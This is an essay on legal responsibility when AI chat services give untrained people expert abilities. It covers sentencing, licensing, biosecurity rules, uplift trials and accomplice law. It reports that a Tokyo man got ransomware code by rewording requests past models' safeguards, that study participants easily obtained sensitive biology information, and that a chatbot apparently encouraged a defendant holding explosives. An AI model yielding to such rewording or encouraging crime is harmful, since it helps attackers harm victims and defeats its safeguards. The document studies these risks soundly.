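# Who is responsible when AI gives a novice an expert's abilities

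## Why the law treats experts and novices differently

Laws in many fields treat trained experts differently from people without that training. A judge can give an accountant a longer sentence for using professional skills to hide a fraud. A state can fine someone who treats the sick without a medical licence, even if the patients recover. Governments that fear an engineered pathogen write rules for universities and laboratories, because the people able to make one have mostly worked there.

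Those rules date from a time when expertise was scarce because it took years to acquire. Chat services built on large AI models have changed that for some tasks. A novice, meaning someone without the training a task has normally required, can now get a working program, a contract or an opinion on a rash within minutes. When the result harms somebody, a court or regulator has to decide who is responsible: the novice, the firm that sold the service, or the company that trained the model.

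The law has relied on the scarcity of expertise in three ways. It assigns experts greater blame, permits them to do certain work, and lets the state oversee dangerous activities by monitoring the experts involved. Each of these practices depends on a belief about how people acquire skill.

### Blame

Federal judges in the United States start sentencing with guidelines that use the facts of a crime to set an offence level, which corresponds to a range of months in prison. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill* (2013) adds two levels if the offender used a "special skill" in a way that significantly helped to commit or conceal the crime. A special skill is one that the general public lacks and that usually requires substantial education, training or licensing. The Commission's examples of people with such skills are pilots, lawyers, doctors, accountants,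 chemists and demolition experts.

A woman named English received the two-level increase for preparing fraudulent tax returns for herself and others. The appeals court upheld it because she had specialized training that the public does not have (opinion on FindLaw). In fiscal year 2025 judges applied the rule to only 1,077 people, or 1.8% of those they sentenced, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments*. That figure also includes people who abused a position of trust.

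The Commission justifies the increase by saying that such offenders "generally are viewed as more culpable", but it does not explain why. Its note on impostors suggests that one reason is danger, because someone who poses as a doctor or a broker has the same opportunity as a real one to commit a crime that is hard to detect. Another possible reason is betrayal, since a profession trained the offender and the public trusted that training. Both reasons could apply to a chemist who makes illegal drugs. A novice who uses an AI model to do what a chemist can do may be just as dangerous without having betrayed any training.

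The rule assumes that people acquire skill slowly and keep it. Courts have broadened the ways a person can acquire skill but kept that assumption. In another opinion on FindLaw, an appeals court accepted years of on-the-job experience in place of formal training. The defendant, Calabrese, knew how lenders approved loans and could work out the lowest income a client needed to get one. Self-taught people can qualify too. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Computer Crimes* (2025), a guide by the Commission's lawyers, describes a First Circuit case about a man who taught himself to break into websites' order logs. The judges held that a court can infer self-education from the skill a defendant displays. That inference is reliable only as long as nobody can display the skill without having learned it.

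### Permission

Licensing applies before anyone is hurt. *Tell Me Mohr*, an article in the University of Oregon's *Cascade*, reports that in the early 1880s West Virginia became the first American state to enact and effectively enforce a restrictive medical licensing law. The law combined educational standards with criminal penalties, as medical licensing still does.

In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a doctor's conviction for practising without a certificate from the state board of health. Dent held a diploma from an eclectic medical college in Cincinnati, but the board decided that the college was not reputable and refused him a certificate. He could also have qualified with ten years of practice or by passing the board's examination, but he had only about six years and did not sit the examination. The trial court fined him $50. The facts that both sides agreed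 on included no injured patient, and the offence did not require one.

Justice Field reasoned in Dent v. West Virginia that everyone may need a doctor, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a doctor has, so the public has to rely on a licence from a body competent to judge. The statute allowed doctors to prove their skill by a diploma, long practice or an examination. Each of these depends on skill coming from study or experience and belonging to a particular person, who can prove it to a board. Dent was hardly a novice, since he had a diploma and had practised for six years. A chat service that offers a diagnosis has neither a diploma nor years of practice, but the person reading its answer is no better able to judge it than Dent's patients were to judge him.

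### A place to stand

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but others could use its results to cause serious harm. American officials regulate it mainly through the places where it is done. The current rules, set out in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026, replace a series of policies that began in 2012. They bar federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and that could have serious consequences for society.

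A university biologist who wants a federal grant for an experiment that might fall under that definition must state in writing whether she thinks it does. Her university has until mid-January 2027 to set up a review body of at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, which weighs the risks with her. A separate independent board then advises the funding agency. If the work later appears to fall under the definition, she must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. After a violation, she or the university can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

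All of this assumes that the people capable of dangerous biology work at institutions that want public money, and that whoever does the research can recognise the danger. The policy defines a project's potential by what people with relevant scientific expertise would expect to happen, and the researcher is the first to apply that test.

For now, the policy affects only research with federal support, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes. The policy says that stopping privately funded research of this kind would take further legislation, and it does not prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 on screening orders for synthetic DNA also relies on funding, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's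 *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals. An agency cannot withdraw funding from someone working at home with a chat service, because that person has no grant.

### Developer, deployer and user

When a person acts with the help of an AI model, the ability they rely on may not be their own. At least two parties, and often three, then have some part in the act.

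The developer is the company that trains a model and makes it available. The deployer is a firm or professional who uses a model in a service or in their own practice, such as a software firm that sells a chat product or a doctor who consults a model about a patient. The user is the person who asks the model for help and acts on the answer. A company that sells a chat service running on its own model is both developer and deployer. When a person downloads a model and runs it on a home computer, there may be no deployer.

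Legislators also use the terms "developer" and "deployer", though not always in the same sense. In the U.S. Congress, the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill from September 2025 that has not become law, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. But according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, its "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, such as a person asking a chat service for a recipe. In Colorado, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports, the governor signed a law on 14 May 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers AI in consequential decisions about people and puts lighter obligations on developers and deployers than the 2024 act it replaces. Whether a rule about "deployers" applies to a firm or an individual user depends on the statute's definitions.

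### Guilt, liability and regulation

Responsibility for a harm can mean several things in law. In a criminal case, the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused did the forbidden act, usually with a particular state of mind, and the result of a conviction is punishment. In a civil case, the person harmed sues and generally has to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true. If they win, they usually receive money to make good the loss. Regulation sets duties in advance, and officials can enforce them even if nobody has been harmed.

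A single act can lead to both criminal penalties and a civil suit. The main US federal statute on computer crime makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, penalties under the statute range from those for a misdemeanour to life in prison, depending on the offence. The statute also lets victims sue for compensation. It defines "loss" as any reasonable cost to the victim, including the cost of responding to the attack, assessing the damage and restoring data, and revenue lost while service was down.

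The categories also overlap. Dent was convicted of a crime for breaking a regulatory rule. Under the July 2026 research policy, a grant recipient must confirm its compliance in terms that tie the confirmation to payment, so a recipient that confirms falsely can face a claim under the law on defrauding the government.

The answers can also differ for the same party. A company may owe damages without having committed a crime, and a person may go to prison but never be able to pay the victim.

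### The shop clerk and the clinic

In this invented case, set in the United States, a shop clerk with no training in programming or computer security has an account with a chat service. One firm sells the service under its own name, using a model that another company trained and supplies. Over several conversations, the clerk uses the service to produce malicious software, then sends it to a clinic. The clinic's systems go down, and it loses $400,000 in restoration costs and income. No patient is hurt.

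The clerk is the user, the firm that sells the chat service is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer. The clinic has no contract with any of them and never agreed to anyone's terms of service.

The scarcity of expertise provides little of its usual protection here. The clerk has the result of a skill without the training and experience that normally come with it, so it is unclear whether the rule on special skill applies. Nobody needs a licence to write software. The shop is not a research institution, and no review body would have heard of the plan.

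Several facts not yet given could change the outcome, sometimes for one party and not the others. Without the AI, the clerk might have done the same thing with a search engine and a ready-made tool, or might never have got past the first step. The clerk may have understood the program well or barely at all. Either company may have built safeguards that the clerk got around, or may have ignored warnings that people were misusing the service.

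### The order of the decisions

Whoever has to settle a case like this faces eight decisions, and the later ones lean on the earlier ones.

1. What did the model contribute? This turns on uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have had, and on the record of the clerk's own conversations.
2. Who is guilty of a crime? The clerk is the obvious candidate. A prosecutor could also ask whether either company helped in a way that the criminal law punishes.
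3. What sentence fits an offender whose skill came from a model? Here the judge has to decide whether a borrowed ability counts as a special skill.
4. Did each party take enough care? The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a person in a given position, and falling below it is negligence. The law may expect different things of a clerk, a professional and a software firm.
5. Has a chatbot practised a profession without a licence? The clerk's case does not raise this, but a service that diagnoses illness or gives legal advice does.
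6. Must the developer pay for the harm? Its model passed through another firm's service and a stranger's hands before it reached the clinic.
7. How should a court divide the $400,000? Lawyers call this apportionment, and it arises only if more than one party is liable.
8. Who should watch over dangerous work before any harm occurs? This one falls mostly to legislators and agencies. It comes last because there is no victim yet, and perhaps no institution to inspect.

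## Finding out what the model contributed

The model may have supplied the expertise behind the clerk's malicious software, or it may only have saved the clerk some time. Guilt, sentence and damages may all depend on which it did.

Choosing between them means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the same person had tried the same thing without the model. Nobody can observe the second case, but researchers can approximate it by comparing groups of people with and without the model. A court can then ask how well the group result fits the person in front of it.

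### How a trial measures uplift

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the internet and a model, and the other can use only the internet. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able and motivated, so a gap in success that is too large to be luck comes from the model. The comparison group keeps the internet because people without a model would still have search engines, videos and forums.

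Access to a model can improve people's performance or worsen it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model alone does as well as people using it, those people may only have been passing on its work. If people using the model do better than both the model alone and people alone, their own judgement added something. Anyone dividing responsibility between a user and a developer needs this information as much as the uplift figure.

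The comparison group is the easiest part to get wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so people who are meant to work without AI may read its answers anyway. They can also use a chat service at home. Both problems make the groups more alike, so the model looks less useful than it is. Badly designed incentives also distort the result, because people who don't care much about a task may not try hard enough to show what they can do.

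A task can also be so hard that almost nobody in either group finishes it, which makes even a large effect difficult to tell from luck. Written tests avoid that problem, but they measure whether someone can describe a procedure, and that person may still be unable to carry it out.

According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most studies will probably recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems. The paper came out of a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The group with access to the model did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to rule out chance.

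### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. Four people in that group later reported using AI occasionally.

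Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success on all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded on all three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

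So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people to finish with a model and 12% without one.

The result also applies to models that developers have since replaced. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that four new leading models came out during the trial. He adds that this kind of trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it, so it may understate what a more practised user could do.

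### Novices at a computer

The effect is much larger on tasks without bench work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of difficult problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those who could use several models from the first half of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

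The design is weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants with no science background did most of the written and multiple-choice work, with models on some tasks and without them on others. A few found some of the questions posted in full online. A blog post criticising the study, *Novice Uplift?* (2026), puts the underlying accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, a big improvement, though most answers were still wrong.

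Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so much of the expertise in the novices' answers probably came from the models. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar with a written task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using a model as for non-experts using the internet.

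Trained people also gain from using a model. In a virology protocol trial that Anthropic published in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, PhD biologists who had a model scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

### Patients, consultants and hackers

The result was the opposite for medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants had to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

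When the models worked alone from the full description, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the comparison group without them. Both groups performed about the same when choosing what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and most people chose wrongly.

Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations to see why. In 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Models also gave bad answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But part of the failure came from what people typed and how they understood the answers, and giving a model more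 medical knowledge does not automatically fix that.

Office work falls in between. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants on data-science tasks that were outside the consultants' own skills and that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Consultants who had ChatGPT and some training in it scored higher on all three tasks than those without, though not as high as professional data scientists. Afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

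The evidence on novices is thinner in computer security, the clerk's field. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examined how close a novice learner using AI could come to the results of entrants in a national computer security contest. It reports that AI made it easier to get started and choose a strategy, but the study did not randomly assign people to work with or without AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) surveyed 41 contestants before and after they used AI, and found that they expected less of it afterwards because of flawed reasoning and code that did not work.

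The evidence on what models can do alone is better. AISI found that the best models completed about half of its apprentice-level security tasks by late 2025, up from fewer than one in ten in late 2023. It also tested the first model that could complete at least one task normally requiring more than ten years of human experience. These results make it plausible that a model could have written the clerk's program, but they do not show what the clerk could have done without one.

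### The know-how nobody writes down

Many specialists doubt that a model can give a novice expertise at all. They think experts differ from novices in their tacit knowledge, the skills that people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words.

In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She argues that people see the technology on sale and wrongly infer that bioweapons are easy to make. She thinks the real obstacle is know-how that is hard to transfer. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera likewise argues that people learn laboratory skill from a mentor at the bench and cannot learn it from reading. The Cambridge trial at first seems to confirm this, since hardly anyone finished and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any model.

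The trial's records complicate that reading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on the DNA task, which starts with a choice of materials and method that needs no manual skill.

Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options at once and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the original count made failure at the hands-on work look more common than it was. The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope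 better with badly worded questions, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single thing. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days under supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The Cambridge trial supports the estimate for basic techniques. More than half of the people who had only the internet grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on learning from a mentor.

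The harder tasks do seem to remain difficult, for models as well as for novices. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. In September 2026 the best agents met about 41% of the criteria. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers using AI heavily but getting less help from it in the laboratory.

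So the objection is strong where a person must finish the work by hand, and stronger where the work requires an expert's judgement about an unfamiliar failure. It is weak where the model's text is the finished product, as with a contract or the clerk's program.

### From a trial to one person

Suppose a trial closely resembles the case in court. Call the success rate with the model p1 and the rate without it p0. Among people who succeeded with the model, the share who would have failed without it is then

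(p1 − p0) / p1

Statisticians call the share of users' successes that needed the model the attributable share. If, for example, 10% of people would succeed without the model and 14% succeed with it, then 10 of every 14 successes would have happened anyway and the other four needed the model, so the share is 29%. If the rates are 2% and 8%, six of every eight successes needed the model, and the share is 75%.

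The share passes one half only when p1 is more than twice p0. That line matters because a civil claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not, although the legal test of causation, which comes up with the developer's liability, involves more than this sum. The same calculation for the biology trials gives these results:

| Result | Without model | With model | Ratio | Attributable share |
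|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | none |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 20% |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 30% |
| Forecast for the core tasks | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based tasks | – | – | 4.16 | 76% |

These figures are less certain than they look. The plausible range around the 1.42 runs from a harmful effect to a share of 62%, so a court cannot determine from that trial whether the true share is above or below one half.

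Odds can mislead too, because the same ratio of odds can correspond to very different shares. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and AISI's figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, a ratio of 4.7 would mean a success rate of about 20% with the model and a share of 75%. If half had succeeded, it would mean a success rate of about 82% with the model and a share of only 39%.

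The formula assumes that the model never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded alone, but sometimes it does. If the success rates are still 10% without the model and 14% with it, but four people in every hundred would have succeeded alone and fail with the model because it gives them bad advice, then only six of the 10 self-sufficient people are among the 14 successes. The other eight successes, or 57%, needed the model.

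A trial measures the number of people helped minus the number hindered, and it cannot separate the two. The attributable share is therefore a lower bound on the chance that the model was needed. In this example, the true chance could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. The wrong advice in the Cambridge transcripts and the poor results of the medical trial both suggest that models do hinder some people.

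If the question is whether the harm would ever have happened, a short trial has the opposite bias and makes the model look more necessary than it was. Someone who would have succeeded without the model in the ninth week counts as a failure in an eight-week trial.

The outcome a trial measures may also be several steps away from the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Cambridge trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The model's share would then be 80% for the laboratory tasks but 50% for outbreaks.

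The defendant may also not resemble the group as a whole. Suppose half the participants in the trial with rates of 2% and 8% had written some code before. They might succeed 4% of the time without the model and 8% with it, while the complete beginners succeed 0% and 8% of the time. The overall share is still 75%, but it is 50% for the people with some experience and 100% for the beginners, so the average describes neither group. Few trials are large enough to measure such differences reliably. Hong and colleagues looked for kinds of people whom models helped more, on the one task with enough successes to analyse, and found none.

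Offenders are also unlike volunteers in ways that no trial records. They chose their own goal, and nobody paid them by the hour.

### The record of a single case

The clerk's conversations are the most direct evidence of what the model supplied. They may show who proposed each step and whether the clerk asked questions that a beginner wouldn't have known to ask. They may also show whether, when the program failed, the clerk worked out why or pasted in the error message and asked for a new version. An examiner can also compare the last version in the conversation with the file that reached the clinic.

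A correct answer in the log does not prove that the person relied on it. In the medical trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, yet people named one in barely a third of their final answers. The amount of use is also a poor guide. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at growing cells, but in AISI's own laboratory studies, people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed.

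The log can also be incomplete. Participants in both biology trials switched between models from different companies, and an offender can do the same, so one chat service may have records of only some of the conversations. The reanalysis of the Cambridge trial needed notebooks as well as conversations, because what people asked for often differed from what they used.

An examiner could also test the model alone in an individual case by giving the same model the same requests, without the clerk's corrections, and seeing whether it produces a working program. The examiner would need to run the test many times, since a model can give different advice in reply to nearly identical messages, and to use the version that was on sale at the time, with the deployer's settings.

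The other half of the comparison is what the clerk could do before using the chat service, and old programs, courses and jobs are evidence of that. A test of the clerk's skill after arrest is weaker evidence, because a defendant may have reason to fail it on purpose. Even a clerk who tried and failed could have produced skilled work through a model. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did better work than the comparison group but were no better at answering technical questions without it afterwards.

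The last thing to establish is what an ordinary search would have found. If a search from that month turns up a finished tool that does the same damage, the model probably saved the clerk some time. The person running the search should have AI answers turned off and should know about as little as the clerk did, because an expert would know which words to type and would recognise results that the clerk would have scrolled past.

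## Deciding who is guilty of the crime

Even if the clerk's conversations showed that the model wrote every line of the malicious program, that would not clear the clerk. Few offences require proof of skill, so a prosecutor need not show that the clerk could have written the program alone. It is harder to say whether anyone else shares the guilt, because a company that supplied the know-how may never have had a particular victim, or even a particular user, in mind.

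### Using a model as a tool

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, an adult who sends a small child into a shop to steal is the thief. Under a similar rule in US federal law, someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is punishable as a principal, or main offender. The clerk's case is simpler than the child's, since no court treats a model as a person who could be innocent or guilty. The model is a tool, and only the clerk has a criminal purpose.

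A person can have that purpose without understanding the technique. The *Utah Code* defines intent as a "conscious objective or desire" to act in a certain way or cause a result, and a poisoner can have that without knowing any chemistry. The main federal computer offence requires an intent to do damage, which a jury can infer from what the clerk asked for, the choice of target and any attempt to hide. A novice may leave clearer evidence of intent than an expert, because someone who doesn't know the technical terms has to describe the result they want in ordinary words.

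Ignorance does matter when it concerns the result. A clerk who believed the program would only show a rude message on the clinic's screens did not intend to shut the clinic down. A lesser federal offence covers people who deliberately get into a computer without permission and recklessly damage it. Under Utah's definition, people are reckless only if they are aware of a serious risk and consciously disregard it. An expert would know that a certain kind of program spreads from one machine to the next, and a novice might not, so the same act can make the expert guiltier. The clerk loses that advantage if the model warned that the program would spread and the clerk sent it anyway.

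Utah has also legislated on this directly. Under a section that took effect on 1 May 2024, a person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause the AI to commit it. The loophole in the title of StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* is presumably a defendant's claim that the AI committed the crime.

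The section adds less than it seems to, because it creates no new crime and the rest of the code still requires a guilty state of mind for every offence except those of strict liability. It does go further than the previous section, on crimes committed with drones, which applies only if the drone was under the person's control at the time. The AI section has no such condition, so it covers a person who sets an agent running and goes to bed. But it is unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to "otherwise causes". If it doesn't, a careless user whose agent breaks into a computer would have to rely for a defence on the state of mind that the offence itself requires.

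The definition of generative AI in Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 13-77-101* (2026) covers systems that are trained on data and designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer, so a coding agent that hardly converses might fall outside it. The agent's user would be guilty under the ordinary rules anyway. The section does not deal with the company that made the model.

### Novices in court

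The clearest conviction so far of an untrained person is that of Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki whom Tokyo police arrested in May 2024. He had no programming experience, according to La Nación's *Arrestan en Tokio a un hombre acusado de crear un virus informático* (2024). The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that investigators believed he had combined answers from several AI systems to make a virus that would encrypt a victim's data and demand cryptocurrency. The police knew of no damage, but the charge was making electronic records that contain unauthorised commands, so the offence was complete once the virus existed.

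According to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*, Hayashi got around the systems' safeguards by rewording his requests and had the code in under six hours. He told police, "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI." *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) reports that the Tokyo District Court found him guilty and gave him a suspended prison sentence. The judge's remarks quoted by Protos are about Hayashi's motive, which the judge called "selfish". Skill is not an element of the offence, so the court did not have to decide how much of the virus was Hayashi's own work.

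A court in Vienna sentenced an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter to two years in prison, eight months of it unconditional, and the judgment is final. Police had arrested him over alleged plans to attack the Israeli embassy and an Islamic centre. He had discussed making and storing explosives with ChatGPT, according to VOL.AT's *Two Years Imprisonment for Vienna IS Supporter*.

Other cases had not reached a verdict when the press covered them. In July 2025, federal prosecutors charged Michael Gann, 55, with building bombs on Long Island with guidance from AI and taking them to Manhattan, according to Newser's *With Help of AI, Man Built 7 Bombs in NYC Plot* (2025). In England, Ben Banham, a supermarket manager, went on trial for possessing explosives with intent to endanger life or cause serious damage. Officers who raided his flat found a homemade device, and 80 properties were evacuated.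 Columbia Gorge News reports that he called his chatbot "Prometheus" and that the court heard the chatbot had encouraged him.

Such encouragement may help a jury understand a defendant's state of mind, but a person talked into a crime is still guilty of it. A human who gave the same encouragement could also be guilty.

### When help is a crime

Under US federal law, a person who aids and abets a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it. The Supreme Court set out the elements of aiding and abetting in Rosemond v. United States (2014). Rosemond took part in a small marijuana sale in Utah. The buyers ran off with the drugs, and either he or a companion fired at them. Prosecutors charged him with using a gun in a drug crime or helping someone else do so.

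Justice Kagan's opinion required an affirmative act that furthers the crime and the intent to help bring it about. The act can be small and help with only one part of the crime, and the prosecutor need not show that the crime would have failed without it. The intent has to cover the whole crime, so Rosemond had to learn that a companion had a gun while he could still walk away. The Court sent the case back because the trial judge had not made that clear to the jury.

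The uplift figures therefore matter less to guilt than the company's purpose. A company that wanted a crime to succeed would be guilty even if it contributed only a little, but without that purpose it would not be guilty however much it contributed. In a footnote, though, the Court left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the gun. A developer that kept serving a user it knew was planning a crime would be in much the same position.

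Two later decisions cover companies that serve the general public. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The law holds a helper liable only for "knowingly providing substantial assistance", which the justices read as requiring conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The less a defendant helped, the more it must have known to be liable, and vice versa. The companies had treated Islamic State like any other user and had no close connection to the nightclub attack.

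In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), which involved more dangerous goods, Mexico alleged that American gunmakers kept supplying dealers who sold to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the gunmakers had helped with, and the gunmakers sold through distributors to both lawful and unlawful dealers. A company that merely knows some customers will misuse its product is not an accomplice, even if it could take steps to reduce the misuse. Failing to act makes a company an accomplice only in rare cases, usually where the law already imposes a duty to act.

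Both were civil suits, but the justices drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting. If general knowledge of misuse is not enough to make someone liable for damages, it is very unlikely to be enough to convict them of a crime.

A prosecutor could answer that a gunmaker sells everyone the same weapon, while a chatbot composes an answer for the particular person asking and may correct their mistakes for an hour. That counts as a lot of help on the scale in Taamneh, and it also sets a chatbot apart from a video site. The justices also said that someone who supplies dangerous enough goods, or supplies goods in an unusual way, might be an accomplice. They cited a 1943 case about a drug company that mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could have needed.

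The trouble with this answer is that software does the tailoring. The morphine company's staff could see the orders mounting up and kept filling them. But a developer's employees train one model and set one policy for millions of users, and none of them decides what to tell the clerk. More help lowers how much knowledge a prosecutor has to prove, but someone at the company must still have that knowledge.

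### When teaching is a crime

Ordinary aiding and abetting requires someone to commit, or at least attempt, the crime. But Congress has made teaching some kinds of knowledge a crime in itself. A 1999 law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers explosives, destructive devices such as grenades, and weapons of mass destruction, including dangerous germs and toxic chemicals. It bans teaching people to make or use them, or distributing information "by any means" about how to do so, if the teacher or distributor intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The law applies to companies and makes no exception for publicly available information.

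Christopher Arthur was an Army veteran who sold manuals on making explosives. In 2021 an informant asked him for help, claiming that federal agents had seized his weapons and that he wanted to be ready when they came back. After hearing this, Arthur gave him instructions for building bombs, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Man Sentenced To 25 Years For Teaching Bomb-Making To Person Targeting Authorities*. At trial Arthur said that he had meant only to prepare people to defend themselves in the violent chaos he expected. Army Times' *Army vet gets 25 years for bomb-making class used to target cops* (2024) reports that a federal court in North Carolina convicted him on nine counts that covered explosives training and unregistered weapons.

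Users also tell chatbots why they want things. If a user types that he needs a bomb for his neighbour's car and gets a recipe, the exchange looks much like Arthur's, except that the reply came from a chatbot instead of a person.

The ban on material support for terrorism requires an even weaker connection to violence. Support includes "expert advice or assistance", which the statute defines as advice drawn from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. The definition does not depend on the adviser's credentials, so advice from a model could fit it. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the ban against people who wanted to teach two listed groups how to use international law and petition the United Nations. It held that supporters need only know that the group is on the government's list or engages in terrorism, so wanting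 to promote peace is no defence. The rule concerns help to organisations, however, so it usually would not cover help to a lone sympathiser.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits how far such rules can go. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual that the hired killer, James Perry, had followed. For the purposes of the case, the publisher conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders and that the book had helped Perry. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution did not bar the suit, and the publisher later settled. The court added that the First Amendment might well protect a publisher that merely foresaw or knew that someone could misuse its information.

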